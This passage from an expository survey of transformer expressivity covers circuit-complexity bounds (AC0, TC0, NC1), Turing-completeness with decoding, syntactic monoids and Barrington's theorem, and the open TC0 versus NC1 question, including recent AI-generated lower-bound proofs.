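So far, the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated. Merrill and Sabharwal give an example in which all Turing machines are numbered and the language consists of every string of $n$ 1s for which machine number $n$ halts. If the machine halts, $C_n$ is a single AND gate over all inputs; otherwise $C_n$ outputs the constant 0. These circuits have depth 1 and tiny size, so the language is in AC0. Yet no algorithm can decide the language or construct $C_n$ from $n$, because either would solve the halting problem.

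Uniformity rules such families out. A family is *logspace-uniform* if a Turing machine, given a string of $n$ 1s, can print $C_n$ using only $O(\log n)$ bits of working memory. A stricter condition, *DLOGTIME-uniformity*, requires an algorithm that answers any question about $C_n$, such as whether one gate feeds another, in $O(\log n)$ steps, which is roughly the time it takes to read the two gates' numbers.

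Hao and colleagues observe that a transformer could contain the same kind of information, since its position encoding could list the Turing machines that halt. A real transformer, by contrast, is a finite program that one algorithm can run at every input length, so a non-uniform bound holds for it but is looser than necessary. Such a bound also doesn't place transformers inside ordinary complexity classes like P, which contain only decidable problems. Uniform TC0, however, lies inside L, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with $O(\log n)$ bits of memory, and L lies inside P.

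To obtain a uniform bound, Merrill and Sabharwal had to show that a machine with very little memory can print their circuits. For a lookup table, the machine steps through all $n^c$ rows with a counter of $c\log_2 n$ bits and computes the function's value for each row. This step relies on the assumption that every function inside the network can be computed with little memory, which rules out a table of which machines halt. Chiang credits a later paper by Merrill and Sabharwal with tightening the result from logspace-uniform to DLOGTIME-uniform.

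| Attention | Numbers | Upper bound | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| unique hard | unrestricted | AC0 | Hao and colleagues |
| average hard | floating-point, $O(\log n)$ bits | TC0 | Merrill and colleagues |
| average hard | exact fractions | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 | Chiang |
| softmax | $O(\log n)$ bits | logspace-uniform TC0, later DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| softmax | polynomially many bits | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 | Chiang |
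| softmax | fixed, rounded at every step | AC0 | Li and colleagues |

### From circuits back to transformers

The upper bound of TC0 could be far too high, so it helps to know how much of TC0 a transformer can reach. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with $2d$ layers that takes a description of a threshold circuit of depth $d$ and a string of input bits, and computes the circuit's output. It uses two layers for each level of gates. In the first, every wire attends to the gate it comes from and copies that gate's value. In the second, every gate attends equally to its incoming wires, obtains the fraction that carry a 1, and compares this fraction with its threshold. Attention with equal weights thus acts as a majority gate. The construction does not show that a transformer recognises every TC0 language unaided, because the circuit is supplied in the input.

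Li and colleagues obtain an exact match by letting the vectors grow polynomially with $n$ and giving each input length its own transformer. Under these conditions, log-precision transformers recognise exactly the languages in non-uniform TC0, and fixed-precision transformers exactly those in non-uniform AC0.

Ehrmuth and Strieker compare transformers with *arithmetic circuits*, whose wires carry whole numbers, fractions or reals instead of bits, and whose gates do arithmetic. Their circuits have constant depth and polynomial size, with gates that add any number of inputs, multiply two inputs, or return the sign of a number. Families of these circuits can compute every function that average-attention transformers compute when small arithmetic circuits replace the feed-forward networks. Conversely, a single transformer can simulate every circuit in such a family if it receives the circuit as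 input. Both results hold over the rationals and over the reals, so constant depth limits these transformers even when their precision is unlimited.

### Turing-completeness

One well-known theorem seems to contradict all of this. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that for every Turing machine some transformer accepts the same language. Their transformer has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces output vectors one at a time and attends to the ones it has already produced. The $t$-th output vector holds the machine's state and the symbol under its head at step $t$. To produce the next vector, the decoder goes through three stages:

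1. A feed-forward network looks up the machine's transition, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction in which to move.
2. Attention averages all the moves so far, counting left as −1 and right as +1. Together with the number of steps, this gives the new position of the head.
3. Attention finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position and copies the symbol written there. If the head has never been there, the symbol comes from the input or is blank.

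A transformer with one encoder layer and three decoder layers can simulate a Turing machine. It stores the tape across its past outputs, unlike the recurrent network of Siegelmann and Sontag, which stores each stack in one number.

The first premise of the circuit argument does not hold in the theorem's setting. Each output vector requires another pass through the decoder, and each pass depends on the previous one, so the depth of the computation grows with the number of steps, which has no limit. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their setting excludes decoders that condition on their own output. Language models condition on their own output when they write out a chain of thought.

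The proof also assumes arbitrary precision, because the position encodings have to distinguish ever more steps. Pérez and colleagues note that fixed precision allows only finitely many encodings, which just enlarge the alphabet. Without further position information, a transformer gives the same output on any two strings that contain each symbol in the same proportions, so it is no longer Turing-complete. But unbounded steps seem to matter more than unbounded precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result that softmax decoders with log precision and no limit on intermediate tokens can simulate any Turing machine.

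### The stored keys and values as a state

A second objection comes from how language models generate text. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier positions, so it does not reprocess the whole string for each new token. It computes a query, key and value for the new token, then adds the key and value to the store. The store looks like a hidden state, and adding a token looks like a transition.

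With future masking, later symbols never alter the vectors at earlier positions, so a transformer that reads from left to right and stores these vectors gives the same answer as one that processes all positions at once. But the store grows with the input. In the setting of Merrill and colleagues, each vector has $O(\log n)$ bits, so $n$ of them take $O(n \log n)$ bits per layer, which is enough to hold the entire string. A state of this size therefore rules out no language, as with state complexity.

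Treating the store as a state also hides how short the chains of dependence are. In a recurrent network, information from the first symbol reaches the thousandth through 999 updates, each of which can transform it. In a 12-layer transformer, each layer's vectors depend on vectors from the layer below, so no chain is longer than 12 layers, even if the store holds a million positions. The circuit argument derives the transformer's limits from this bound on chain length.

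### Bounded contexts

A deployed model has a maximum input length and a fixed number of bits. It accepts only finitely many strings, so its language is regular, and a DFA with one state for each possible prefix recognises it. On this view, TC0 and the Chomsky hierarchy are both irrelevant.

A transformer with a fixed context length is a finite automaton, but the automaton is too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a context of 2,048, the DFA would need up to about $10^{9169}$ states. A laptop is also a finite automaton by the same reasoning, yet programmers analyse sorting algorithms for lists of any length, because the program does not change when the memory grows. Kolaitis and Sengupta likewise treat context length as a property of the input, not a parameter of the transformer. An asymptotic bound then means that if a problem lies outside the class, no single setting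 of the weights solves it at every length under the stated precision. Some other resource, such as the number of layers, would have to grow with the input.

Log precision is a reasonable idealisation because a 16-bit number has at least $\log_2 n$ bits for every input length $n$ up to 65,536. Over that range, fixed precision and log precision are hard to distinguish.

The objection does succeed if the theorems are read as giving the length at which a transformer must begin to fail, because they do not give one. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their bounds apply only to sufficiently long inputs, that practical transformers may well solve difficult problems on short ones, and that the analysis has yet to be extended to small $n$. The table with $2^{1782}$ rows shows how large the gap can be between an asymptotic bound and a limit at a practical length. Predicting failure at 50 or 5,000 symbols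 requires either a sharper theorem or an experiment.

### The parallelism tradeoff

TC0 is in effect the class of problems that many processors can solve together in a constant number of steps, if counting is allowed as a step. Transformers fall into this class because they are highly parallel. During training, a transformer processes all positions of a text at once, whereas a recurrent network with non-linear updates has to work through them in order. This parallelism also made transformers successful, since training on very large amounts of text seems to require it. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and they call this the *parallelism tradeoff*.

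Unless uniform TC0 equals P, log-precision transformers cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly on inputs of every size. Under the same condition, they cannot decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar, supplied along with a string, generates that string. Both problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

Merrill and Sabharwal present the tradeoff between parallelism and power as speculation, and the support for it is uneven. The three premises don't involve queries and keys, so the same proof covers any network with a fixed number of layers whose operations have TC0 circuits. But the loss of power is conditional for everything between TC0 and P, since nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Constant depth is also an extreme form of parallelism. Circuits of logarithmic depth need only a few more steps each time the input doubles, and they recognise every regular language,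 so an architecture could give up a little parallelism and perhaps gain a good deal of power. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest that the limits might be an advantage if they narrow the range of solutions training has to choose from, but they say they have no evidence for this.

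## Which regular languages fall into which circuit class

A DFA takes $n$ steps to read $n$ symbols, while the circuit for a transformer has the same depth at every input length. Finding out which regular languages a fixed-depth circuit can recognise therefore requires a description of the DFA that does not depend on reading from left to right, such as the syntactic monoid.

### The syntactic monoid

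Take the smallest DFA for a language. Every string $w$ induces a transformation of its states, which sends each state $q$ to the state the machine reaches from $q$ by reading $w$. A DFA with $k$ states has at most $k^k$ transformations, so infinitely many strings share finitely many of them. Reading $u$ and then $v$ composes their transformations. The syntactic monoid is the set of all transformations that strings induce, with composition as its multiplication. (A monoid is a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element, which here is the transformation of the empty string.)

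The transition monoid of PARITY's two-state automaton has two elements. A string with an even number of 1s maps each state to itself, and a string with an odd number of 1s swaps the two states.

The smallest DFA for $(ab)^*$ has three states: "start", which accepts, "after a", and "dead", which the machine never leaves. Its monoid has six elements out of a possible 27:

| Strings | From "start" | From "after a" | Element |
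|---|---|---|---|
| empty | start | after a | 1 |
| a, aba, ababa, … | after a | dead | $a$ |
| b, bab, babab, … | dead | start | $b$ |
| ab, abab, … | start | dead | $ab$ |
| ba, baba, … | dead | after a | $ba$ |
| anything containing aa or bb | dead | dead | 0 |

A string belongs to $(ab)^*$ exactly when its element is 1 or $ab$, the two that take "start" to itself.

Composition is associative, so a circuit can multiply the transformations of a long string in any grouping. It can multiply neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those products, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 symbols. Each multiplication is a lookup in a table of fixed size, so the depth grows like $\log n$. NC1 therefore contains every regular language. Whether constant depth is enough depends on the monoid's multiplication table, and in particular on the groups inside it.

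### Aperiodic, solvable and non-solvable

A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse. A subset of a monoid can also form a group, whose identity may differ from the monoid's. The monoid of PARITY is the two-element group $\mathbb{Z}_2$. In the monoid of $(ab)^*$, every group has only one element. For example, $\{ab\}$ is a group because $ab \cdot ab = ab$.

A monoid is *aperiodic* if every group inside it has just one element. Equivalently, the powers $x, x^2, x^3, \dots$ of each element eventually stop changing. In the DFA, repeating a string then never makes the machine cycle among two or more states. Li and colleagues used this property in their argument about fixed-precision sums. A regular language is star-free if one can define it with union, concatenation and complement but no Kleene star. Schützenberger proved in 1965 that the star-free languages are exactly the regular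 languages whose syntactic monoid is aperiodic.

Larger groups differ in how far they are from being commutative. The commutator of $x$ and $y$ is $xyx^{-1}y^{-1}$, which is the identity when $xy = yx$. The commutators of a group generate a subgroup, the commutators of that subgroup generate another, and so on. The group is *solvable* if this process reaches the identity alone. A commutative group takes one step, the group of six permutations of three objects takes two, and the group of 24 permutations of four objects takes three. The process never reaches the identity alone for five objects, because the commutators of the 120 permutations generate the 60 even ones, and the commutators of those generate the same 60 again. A monoid is solvable if every group inside it is solvable.

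A circuit can multiply elements of a solvable group by modular counting, in a fixed number of stages. Every permutation of three objects has the form $r^k s^e$, where $r$ is a rotation, $s$ is a swap, $k$ is 0, 1 or 2, and $e$ is 0 or 1. Moving a swap past a rotation reverses the rotation, so

$$r^{k_1}s^{e_1}\, r^{k_2}s^{e_2}\cdots r^{k_n}s^{e_n} = r^K s^E, \qquad K = \sum_i (-1)^{e_1+\dots+e_{i-1}}\,k_i \bmod 3, \qquad E = \sum_i e_i \bmod 2.$$

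The first stage counts modulo 2 for all prefixes in parallel, which gives $E$ and the signs. The second stage counts modulo 3, which gives $K$. The 60 even permutations of five objects have no decomposition into modular counting stages like these.

### The classification

ACC0 is AC0 with added gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by some fixed number. It lies between AC0 and TC0, because TC0's majority gates can do the same test.

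Barrington and Thérien connected solvable monoids with ACC0 in 1988. In 1992 Barrington, Compton, Straubing and Thérien determined exactly which regular languages are in AC0. Together with Barrington's theorem, proved below, these results place every regular language:

| Syntactic monoid | Circuit class |
|---|---|
| passes the length test (all aperiodic monoids do) | AC0 |
| fails the length test, but is solvable | ACC0, and not AC0 |
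| non-solvable | NC1-complete |

A language is NC1-complete if it is in NC1 and AC0 circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it.

The length test is needed because PARITY and $(aa)^*$ have the same monoid, $\mathbb{Z}_2$, yet only PARITY is outside AC0. The input's length decides membership in $(aa)^*$, so the circuit for each length is a constant. Under the 1992 theorem's length test, a regular language is in AC0 exactly when, for every $t$, the transformations that strings of length $t$ induce include no group with more than one element.

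PARITY fails this test at $t = 1$, because the symbols 0 and 1 induce the two elements of $\mathbb{Z}_2$. The language $(aa)^*$ passes, because the alphabet $\{a\}$ has only one string of each length, and so each length gives only one transformation.

The condition is needed because a circuit's inputs have fixed positions. Suppose strings of length $t$ induce a group with more than one element. That group contains an element $g$ of prime order $p$. Given a bit string, we can replace each 1 with a $t$-symbol string for $g$ and each 0 with a $t$-symbol string for the identity. An AC0 circuit for the language, applied to the result, would determine whether the number of 1s is divisible by $p$, which no AC0 circuit can compute. The substitution works because every bit becomes a block of the same length. In $(aa)^*$, the strings for the two group elements have different lengths, such as a and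 aa, so the position of each block would depend on the bits before it.

Majority gates let TC0 recognise many non-regular languages, but unless TC0 = NC1, they add no regular languages to those that circuits with modular gates can recognise. A regular language with a solvable monoid is already in ACC0, and one with a non-solvable monoid is as hard as anything in NC1.

### Why PARITY is outside AC0

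The 1992 theorem depends on a lower bound for modular counting. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved this bound for PARITY by fixing most of the inputs at random and leaving the rest free. Whatever values the fixed inputs take, the remaining function is PARITY on the free bits or its negation, whereas an AC0 circuit tends to become much simpler when its inputs are fixed this way.

Suppose each input of a 20-input AND gate is left free with probability 1/10 and otherwise set by a fair coin flip. The gate becomes the constant 0 if any input is set to 0, and the probability that none is set to 0 is $0.55^{20}$, about six in a million. Gates with many inputs therefore tend to become constants, while gates with few inputs already depend on few bits.

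Håstad's 1986 switching lemma makes this precise for two layers of gates. Suppose each variable in an OR of AND gates, each with at most $w$ inputs, is left free with probability $p$ and otherwise set to a random bit. With probability at least $1-(5pw)^s$, the remaining circuit can be rewritten as an AND of OR gates with at most $s$ inputs each. If $w = 10$, $p = 1/100$ and $s = 20$, the probability of failure is at most $2^{-20}$, so some single choice of fixed inputs works for up to about a million such pairs of layers at once.

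After the switch, the new AND gates sit directly below another layer of AND gates, so the two layers merge and the depth falls by one. Repeating this reduces the circuit to an OR of narrow ANDs (or the reverse). Fixing the few inputs that satisfy a single AND then makes the circuit constant. PARITY is never constant while a bit is free, so if any bits are still free after this, the circuit does not compute PARITY.

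Furst, Saxe and Sipser obtained a lower bound only slightly above polynomial on the size of constant-depth circuits for PARITY. Håstad's lemma shows that a circuit of depth $d$ for PARITY, not counting NOT gates at the inputs, needs size at least $2^{c\,n^{1/(d-1)}}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Splitting the input into blocks gives circuits that match this bound up to the constant in the exponent. Meiburg (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to check a proof that PARITY is not in AC0. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes the quantum counterpart, that PARITY is not in QAC0, a class of constant-depth quantum circuits.

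Grewal and Kumar, in *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations*, describe a second technique from the same decade, the polynomial method of Razborov and Smolensky. It approximates a circuit by a low-degree polynomial, and it still works if the circuit has gates that count modulo a prime $p$. Constant-depth circuits of polynomial size with these gates cannot compute MAJORITY or count modulo a different prime. With parity gates, for example, they cannot tell whether the number of 1s is divisible by 3. Composite moduli are much harder to analyse. Williams's lower bounds for ACC0 concern languages in very large classes such as NEXP, the problems that a nondeterministic machine solves in exponential time. They do not rule out that ACC0 contains the S5 word problem.

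### Hahn's argument against hard attention

Hahn's 2020 proof that unique hard attention cannot recognise PARITY works directly on the transformer, by fixing some of its input symbols.

The case of one layer and one head shows the idea. Suppose the answer comes from an end marker at the last position, so the query is the same for all inputs. The score at position $j$ depends only on the symbol there, so each position has two possible scores. Suppose position 7 is the leftmost position that can reach the highest possible score, and it does so with the symbol 1. Ties go to the leftmost position, so once that symbol is fixed to 1, the head attends to position 7 whatever the other symbols are, and the output is constant. With $H$ heads, fixing at most $H$ symbols in turn makes the output constant.

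This does not rule out a language such as "the string contains a 1", where fixing one symbol can determine the answer, but it does rule out PARITY on more than $H$ bits.

With more layers, the vectors at all $n$ positions matter, and each position has its own favourite place to look. Fixing a favourite for every position could use up the whole input. Hahn instead gives each head at each position a list of the $k$ positions with the highest attainable scores, one list for each possible query. The next steps are:

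1. Fix outright the positions that occur in very many lists. The lists have a bounded total length per position, so only a small fraction of positions can be this popular.
2. Fix a further fraction of the inputs at random. A list is settled if at least one of its positions receives the symbol that gives its best score, because attention then never goes beyond the list. The probability of missing all $k$ positions shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.
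3. Conclude that some choice settles every list at once. This follows from the Lovász local lemma, a result about many unlikely events each of which depends on only a few others.

After this, the first-layer vector at a position depends on its own symbol and on at most $k$ positions for each head and each of the two queries, which is at most $1 + 2kH$ inputs, or 41 if $k = 10$ and $H = 2$. Repeating the procedure for each layer makes this number grow quickly, but it never depends on $n$. The transformer's answer therefore depends on at most a constant number $c$ of inputs, while most of the input is still free. For large $n$, some free bit lies outside those $c$, and flipping it changes the parity but not the transformer's answer.

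The argument also covers Dyck-1 if a block of opening brackets at the start and a block of closing brackets at the end are reserved, so that the symbols fixed in between can still be part of a balanced string. Reversing one bracket that has no effect on the transformer's output makes such a string unbalanced, but the transformer still accepts it.

Like the proof of the AC0 bound, this one allows arbitrary position encodings and arbitrary functions at each position. It does not carry over to softmax, which gives every position some weight. For softmax, Hahn proved a weaker result. If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, no weight exceeds $e^{2B}/n$ on a string of length $n$, so changing one symbol moves the final output by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, but the difference between their output probabilities vanishes as the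 strings get longer. The two probabilities may still lie on opposite sides of one half, so a softmax transformer that recognises PARITY is possible. The argument also assumes that no function in the network is arbitrarily steep. Strobl and colleagues point out that layer normalisation satisfies this only if one adds a positive constant to the variance before dividing.

### Barrington's theorem

PARITY is not in AC0, but it is in TC0, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. In 1989, Barrington published a proof that products of permutations of five objects can simulate every circuit in NC1. The S5 word problem is therefore likely to be outside TC0, since TC0 is believed to be smaller than NC1.

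A *permutation program* is a list of instructions. Each specifies one input bit and two permutations, one to use if the bit is 1 and the other if it is 0. Running the program on an input means multiplying the selected permutations in order. The program computes a Boolean function $f$ with the permutation $\sigma$ if the product is $\sigma$ whenever $f = 1$ and the identity whenever $f = 0$.

Throughout, $\sigma$ is a 5-cycle, a permutation that moves all five objects around a single loop. Write $(1\,2\,3\,4\,5)$ for the one that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on, and apply products from left to right. The proof rests on two 5-cycles whose commutator is again a 5-cycle:

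$$\alpha = (1\,2\,3\,4\,5), \qquad \beta = (1\,3\,5\,4\,2), \qquad \alpha\beta\alpha^{-1}\beta^{-1} = (1\,3\,2\,5\,4).$$

As a check on the first entry, $\alpha$ sends 1 to 2, $\beta$ sends 2 to 1, $\alpha^{-1}$ sends 1 to 5, and $\beta^{-1}$ sends 5 to 3, so the product sends 1 to 3.

Any formula built from AND, OR and NOT then becomes a program, gate by gate:

- A single input bit takes one instruction, which gives $\sigma$ for 1 and the identity for 0.
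- One can exchange $\sigma$ for any other 5-cycle $\tau$ at no cost. There is always a permutation $\theta$ with $\tau = \theta\sigma\theta^{-1}$, so it is enough to multiply the first instruction by $\theta$ on the left and the last by $\theta^{-1}$ on the right.
- For NOT $f$, take a program that computes $f$ with $\sigma^{-1}$ and multiply its last instruction by $\sigma$. The product is now the identity if $f = 1$ and $\sigma$ if $f = 0$.
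- For $f$ AND $g$, join four programs: $f$ with $\alpha$, $g$ with $\beta$, $f$ with $\alpha^{-1}$, and $g$ with $\beta^{-1}$. If both functions are 1, the product is the commutator, a 5-cycle. If $f = 0$, it is $\beta\beta^{-1}$, the identity. If $g = 0$, it is $\alpha\alpha^{-1}$, also the identity.
- OR follows from AND and NOT, since $f$ OR $g$ is NOT (NOT $f$ AND NOT $g$).

Only AND and OR make the program longer, by a factor of at most four. A formula of depth $d$ therefore becomes a product of at most $4^d$ permutations. An NC1 circuit has depth at most $c\log_2 n$ for some constant $c$, and copying its shared gates turns it into a formula of the same depth. The program's length is therefore at most $4^{c\log_2 n} = n^{2c}$, which is polynomial. For 1,024 input bits and depth 10, this bound is about a million permutations.

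The result surprised complexity theorists because such a program has so little memory. MAJORITY is in NC1, so a polynomially long program can decide it while storing only an arrangement of five objects. No DFA can recognise MAJORITY, but the program can because it reads each input bit many times instead of once, as a DFA does.

Suppose some TC0 circuit family solves the S5 word problem. Each permutation in the program for an NC1 language depends on a single input bit, so computing the whole sequence adds only constant depth. The TC0 circuit then tests whether the product is the identity. Every language in NC1 would therefore have a TC0 circuit family, so TC0 would equal NC1. If the two classes differ, the S5 word problem is a regular language outside TC0, and no transformer to which the TC0 bound applies can recognise it.

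The S5 word problem is outside AC0, whether or not TC0 equals NC1. Replacing each 1 in a bit string with the permutation that swaps objects 1 and 2, and each 0 with the identity, gives a sequence whose product is the identity exactly when the number of 1s is even. An AC0 circuit for the word problem would therefore also compute PARITY, which is impossible. Transformers with unique hard attention recognise only languages in AC0, so they cannot recognise the S5 word problem.

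The proof also shows why solvability is the dividing line. Deeper formulas need commutators of commutators, nested once for each level of AND gates. In a solvable group these all become the identity after a fixed number of levels (three for permutations of four objects), so the construction fails. Barrington and Thérien's 1988 theorem extends programs to any finite monoid. Polynomially long programs over aperiodic monoids decide exactly the languages in AC0, those over solvable monoids exactly the languages in ACC0, and those over all finite monoids exactly the languages in NC1, all without a uniformity condition. These circuit classes can therefore be described by automata that may reread their input in an order that depends on $n$.

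### Two ways of ordering languages

| Language | Chomsky level | States of smallest DFA | Syntactic monoid | Smallest known class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(ab)^*$ | regular | 3 | aperiodic | AC0 |
| $(aa)^*$ | regular | 2 | solvable group, but passes the length test | AC0 |
| PARITY | regular | 2 | solvable group | ACC0, not in AC0 |
| S5 word problem | regular | 120 | non-solvable group | NC1-complete |
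| Dyck-2 | context-free | infinitely many | infinite | TC0, not in AC0 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | context-sensitive | infinitely many | infinite | AC0 |

The language in the last row, $a^nb^nc^n$, needs only a simple circuit for each input length, although no automaton with a single stack can recognise it, because it contains at most one string of each length. If the length is divisible by 3, the circuit is a single AND that checks for a's in the first third, b's in the second and c's in the last; otherwise it is the constant 0. A transformer with unique hard attention can also recognise the language if its position encoding marks which third a position is in and whether the length is divisible by 3. Each position checks its own symbol, and the last position uses attention to look for a mismatch.

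Recognising Dyck-2 requires counting but not a stack. Majority gates can compute the nesting depth after every prefix in parallel. The partner of an opening bracket is the first later position where the depth returns to its value before that bracket, and a constant-depth circuit can check every pair of positions to find these partners. In `([)]`, the depths are 1, 2, 1, 0, so the partner of the round bracket at position 1 is at position 4. That position holds a square bracket, so the circuit rejects. AC0 circuits cannot recognise Dyck-2, because counting reduces to bracket matching. If $n$ opening round brackets are added before a string of $n$ round brackets and $n$ closing ones after it, the result is balanced exactly when the original string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Strobl and colleagues note that the language becomes star-free, and so falls into AC0, if the nesting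 depth is limited to a constant.

Context-free languages span an even wider range of complexity classes. The language $a^nb^n$ is in AC0, for the same reason as $a^nb^nc^n$. According to Strobl and colleagues, the set of true Boolean formulas without variables is context-free and NC1-complete. In 1975, Sudborough constructed a context-free language that is complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory. If NL is larger than L, as most theorists suspect, this language is outside NC1.

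The number of states in a DFA is also a poor guide to the circuit class of its language. A two-state DFA can recognise a language outside AC0, while an aperiodic DFA with a million states still recognises a language in AC0. The number of states measures the memory needed to process the input sequentially, whereas circuit classes measure how much the computation can be shortened when the whole input is available at once.

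### Is TC0 different from NC1?

The status of the S5 word problem depends on a conjecture that still appears to be open in early December 2026. The conjecture concerns threshold circuits, whose gates compare a count or weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. *TC0 wires*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems last verified in August 2026, gives the best known lower bound for these circuits at depth $d$, which is that computing PARITY takes at least about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires, where $c$ is about 2.41. At depth 5 with a million inputs, this is about 1.2 million wires, barely more than one per input.

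The known methods seem unable to go much further. Grewal and Kumar cite the natural proofs barrier of Razborov and Rudich, which shows that neither random restrictions nor the polynomial method can prove a superpolynomial lower bound for TC0. Both methods find an efficiently testable property that most functions have and that functions computed by small circuits lack. For TC0, such a property would distinguish random functions from pseudorandom functions that TC0 circuits compute. Naor and Reingold showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that TC0 circuits can compute secure pseudorandom functions, so a proof of this kind would break the security of those functions.

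Yet a small improvement in the wire bound would be enough. In 2010 Allender and Koucký showed that TC0 differs from NC1 if, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, evaluating Boolean formulas takes $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ wires at every constant depth. The S5 word problem has the same property, and there the reason is easy to see. Suppose circuits with $n^k$ wires solve it at some constant depth. Cut the sequence into blocks of $n^\delta$ permutations, multiply each block with a small circuit, and repeat with the results. The first round takes

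$$n^{1-\delta}\cdot (n^{\delta})^k = n^{1+\delta(k-1)}$$

wires, later rounds take fewer, and about $1/\delta$ rounds finish the job. For $k = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$ that is about $n^{1.1}$ wires, at 20 times the depth. Any polynomial-size solution therefore shrinks to almost linear size at some larger constant depth, so ruling out the almost linear circuits would rule out all of them. *TC0 wires* also reports a 2019 theorem by Chen and Tell, which would allow the exponent to shrink with depth. It would suffice to prove the bound $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ for every $c > 1$, instead of 2.41, and for an NC1-complete problem instead of PARITY.

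On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof that VP ≠ VNP, a lower bound that is related to this subject but does not settle it. The theorem states that the permanent, a relative of the determinant in which all terms have a plus sign, has no polynomial-size family of algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers instead of operating on bits. Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives Anthropic's bound as $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ and explains that it implies no separation of Boolean classes because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than circuits that operate on bits.

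Even a Boolean version would leave the question about S5 open, because separating TC0 from NC1 requires a problem in NC1 that lies outside TC0, and nobody expects the permanent to be in NC1. Strobl and colleagues list the permanent among the problems already known to lie outside uniform TC0, and that result has not separated the two classes. The new proofs may matter more for their method. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, observes that both end with diagonalisation, which constructs an object that differs from everything on a list, and that this should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier.

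The other result concerns Boolean circuits. OpenAI's paper of November 24 on matrix multiplication contains a lower bound for element distinctness, which asks whether all numbers in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) uses Lean to carry this bound over to ordinary circuits. If the list has $n$ bits in total, a circuit of two-input gates needs size at least proportional to $n(\log n)^\eta$, for some unspecified $\eta > 0$. According to Grewal and Kumar, the previous best lower bound for any explicit function was about $3.1n$.

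This bound is a landmark in circuit complexity, but it has no bearing on whether TC0 equals NC1. Element distinctness is in AC0, because a circuit can compare all pairs of numbers in parallel and combine the results with one AND gate. The bound also applies to circuits of any depth, and no such bound can hold for the S5 word problem, because a chain of gates can simulate its DFA step by step using a number of gates proportional to $n$. If the word problem is hard, it is because the circuit must have constant depth.

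A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would make the limit on transformers unconditional. No log-precision softmax transformer, and no transformer with average hard attention and the precision limits described earlier, could then recognise the S5 word problem or any other regular language with a non-solvable monoid. For these transformers, a proof that the uniform versions of the two classes differ would be enough.

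If TC0 = NC1, every regular language would be in TC0, so the TC0 bound would not exclude any of them. Ordinary transformers might still not recognise them all, since nobody has shown that each language in TC0 can be recognised by a single transformer of fixed width. The log-precision transformers of Li and colleagues, whose vectors grow with $n$ and whose weights may differ for each input length, would recognise the S5 word problem. Equality would also limit how much depth helps threshold circuits. The word problem would have polynomial-size threshold circuits of some fixed depth $D$, and Barrington's translation would give every language in NC1 such circuits only a constant number of levels deeper. Beyond that depth, adding a constant number of levels would not let polynomial-size threshold circuits recognise any more languages.

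## Exact characterisations: star-free languages, temporal logic and counting

Transformers with unique hard attention recognise only languages in AC0. Lin and Barcelo cite a 2024 proof that AC0 also contains languages that no such transformer recognises, whatever its position encodings.

Without position encodings, these transformers cannot recognise $(aa)^*$. On a string of a's, every position starts with the same vector, and under future masking each layer can make only a few positions near the start differ from the rest. All positions after some point therefore have the same final vector, so the transformer gives the same answer for all sufficiently long strings of a's, whether their length is even or odd.

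Theorists now know exactly which languages each of several versions of the transformer recognises. Most of these results use temporal logic, which was originally about events in time.

### Linear temporal logic

In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula is true or false at each position of a string. The simplest formulas are the symbols themselves, so $a$ is true wherever the string has an a. Larger formulas combine smaller ones with AND, OR, NOT and the operator "since". The formula $\varphi$ since $\psi$ is true at position $i$ if $\psi$ is true at some earlier position $j$ and $\varphi$ is true at every position strictly between $j$ and $i$.

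The formula $\mathbf{Y}\psi$ ("yesterday") is short for (false since $\psi$). It means that $\psi$ was true at the previous position, because "false" cannot hold at any position between $j$ and $i$. The formula $\mathbf{P}\psi$ ("past") is short for (true since $\psi$) and means that $\psi$ was true at some earlier position. A string belongs to a formula's language if the formula is true at the string's last position.

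Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, give this formula for the non-empty strings in $(ab)^*$:

$$b \;\wedge\; \mathbf{H}\big(b \to \mathbf{Y}a\big) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{H}\big((a \wedge \mathbf{Y}\,\text{true}) \to \mathbf{Y}b\big),$$

where $\mathbf{H}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true here and at every earlier position. The last symbol must be b, every b must directly follow an a, and every a after the first position must directly follow a b. The string abba fails at its last symbol, abb fails at its second b, and aab fails at its second a.

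LTL usually also has "until", the mirror image of "since". Gabbay and colleagues showed in 1980 that it adds no languages if the last position gives the answer. By theorems of Kamp and of McNaughton and Papert, LTL defines exactly the star-free languages, which are the regular languages with an aperiodic syntactic monoid. The language $(ab)^*$ is one of them in spite of the star in its name, because it is the complement of

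$$b\Sigma^* \,\cup\, \Sigma^*a \,\cup\, \Sigma^*aa\Sigma^* \,\cup\, \Sigma^*bb\Sigma^*,$$

and $\Sigma^*$ is itself the complement of the empty set.

### Hard attention computes "since"

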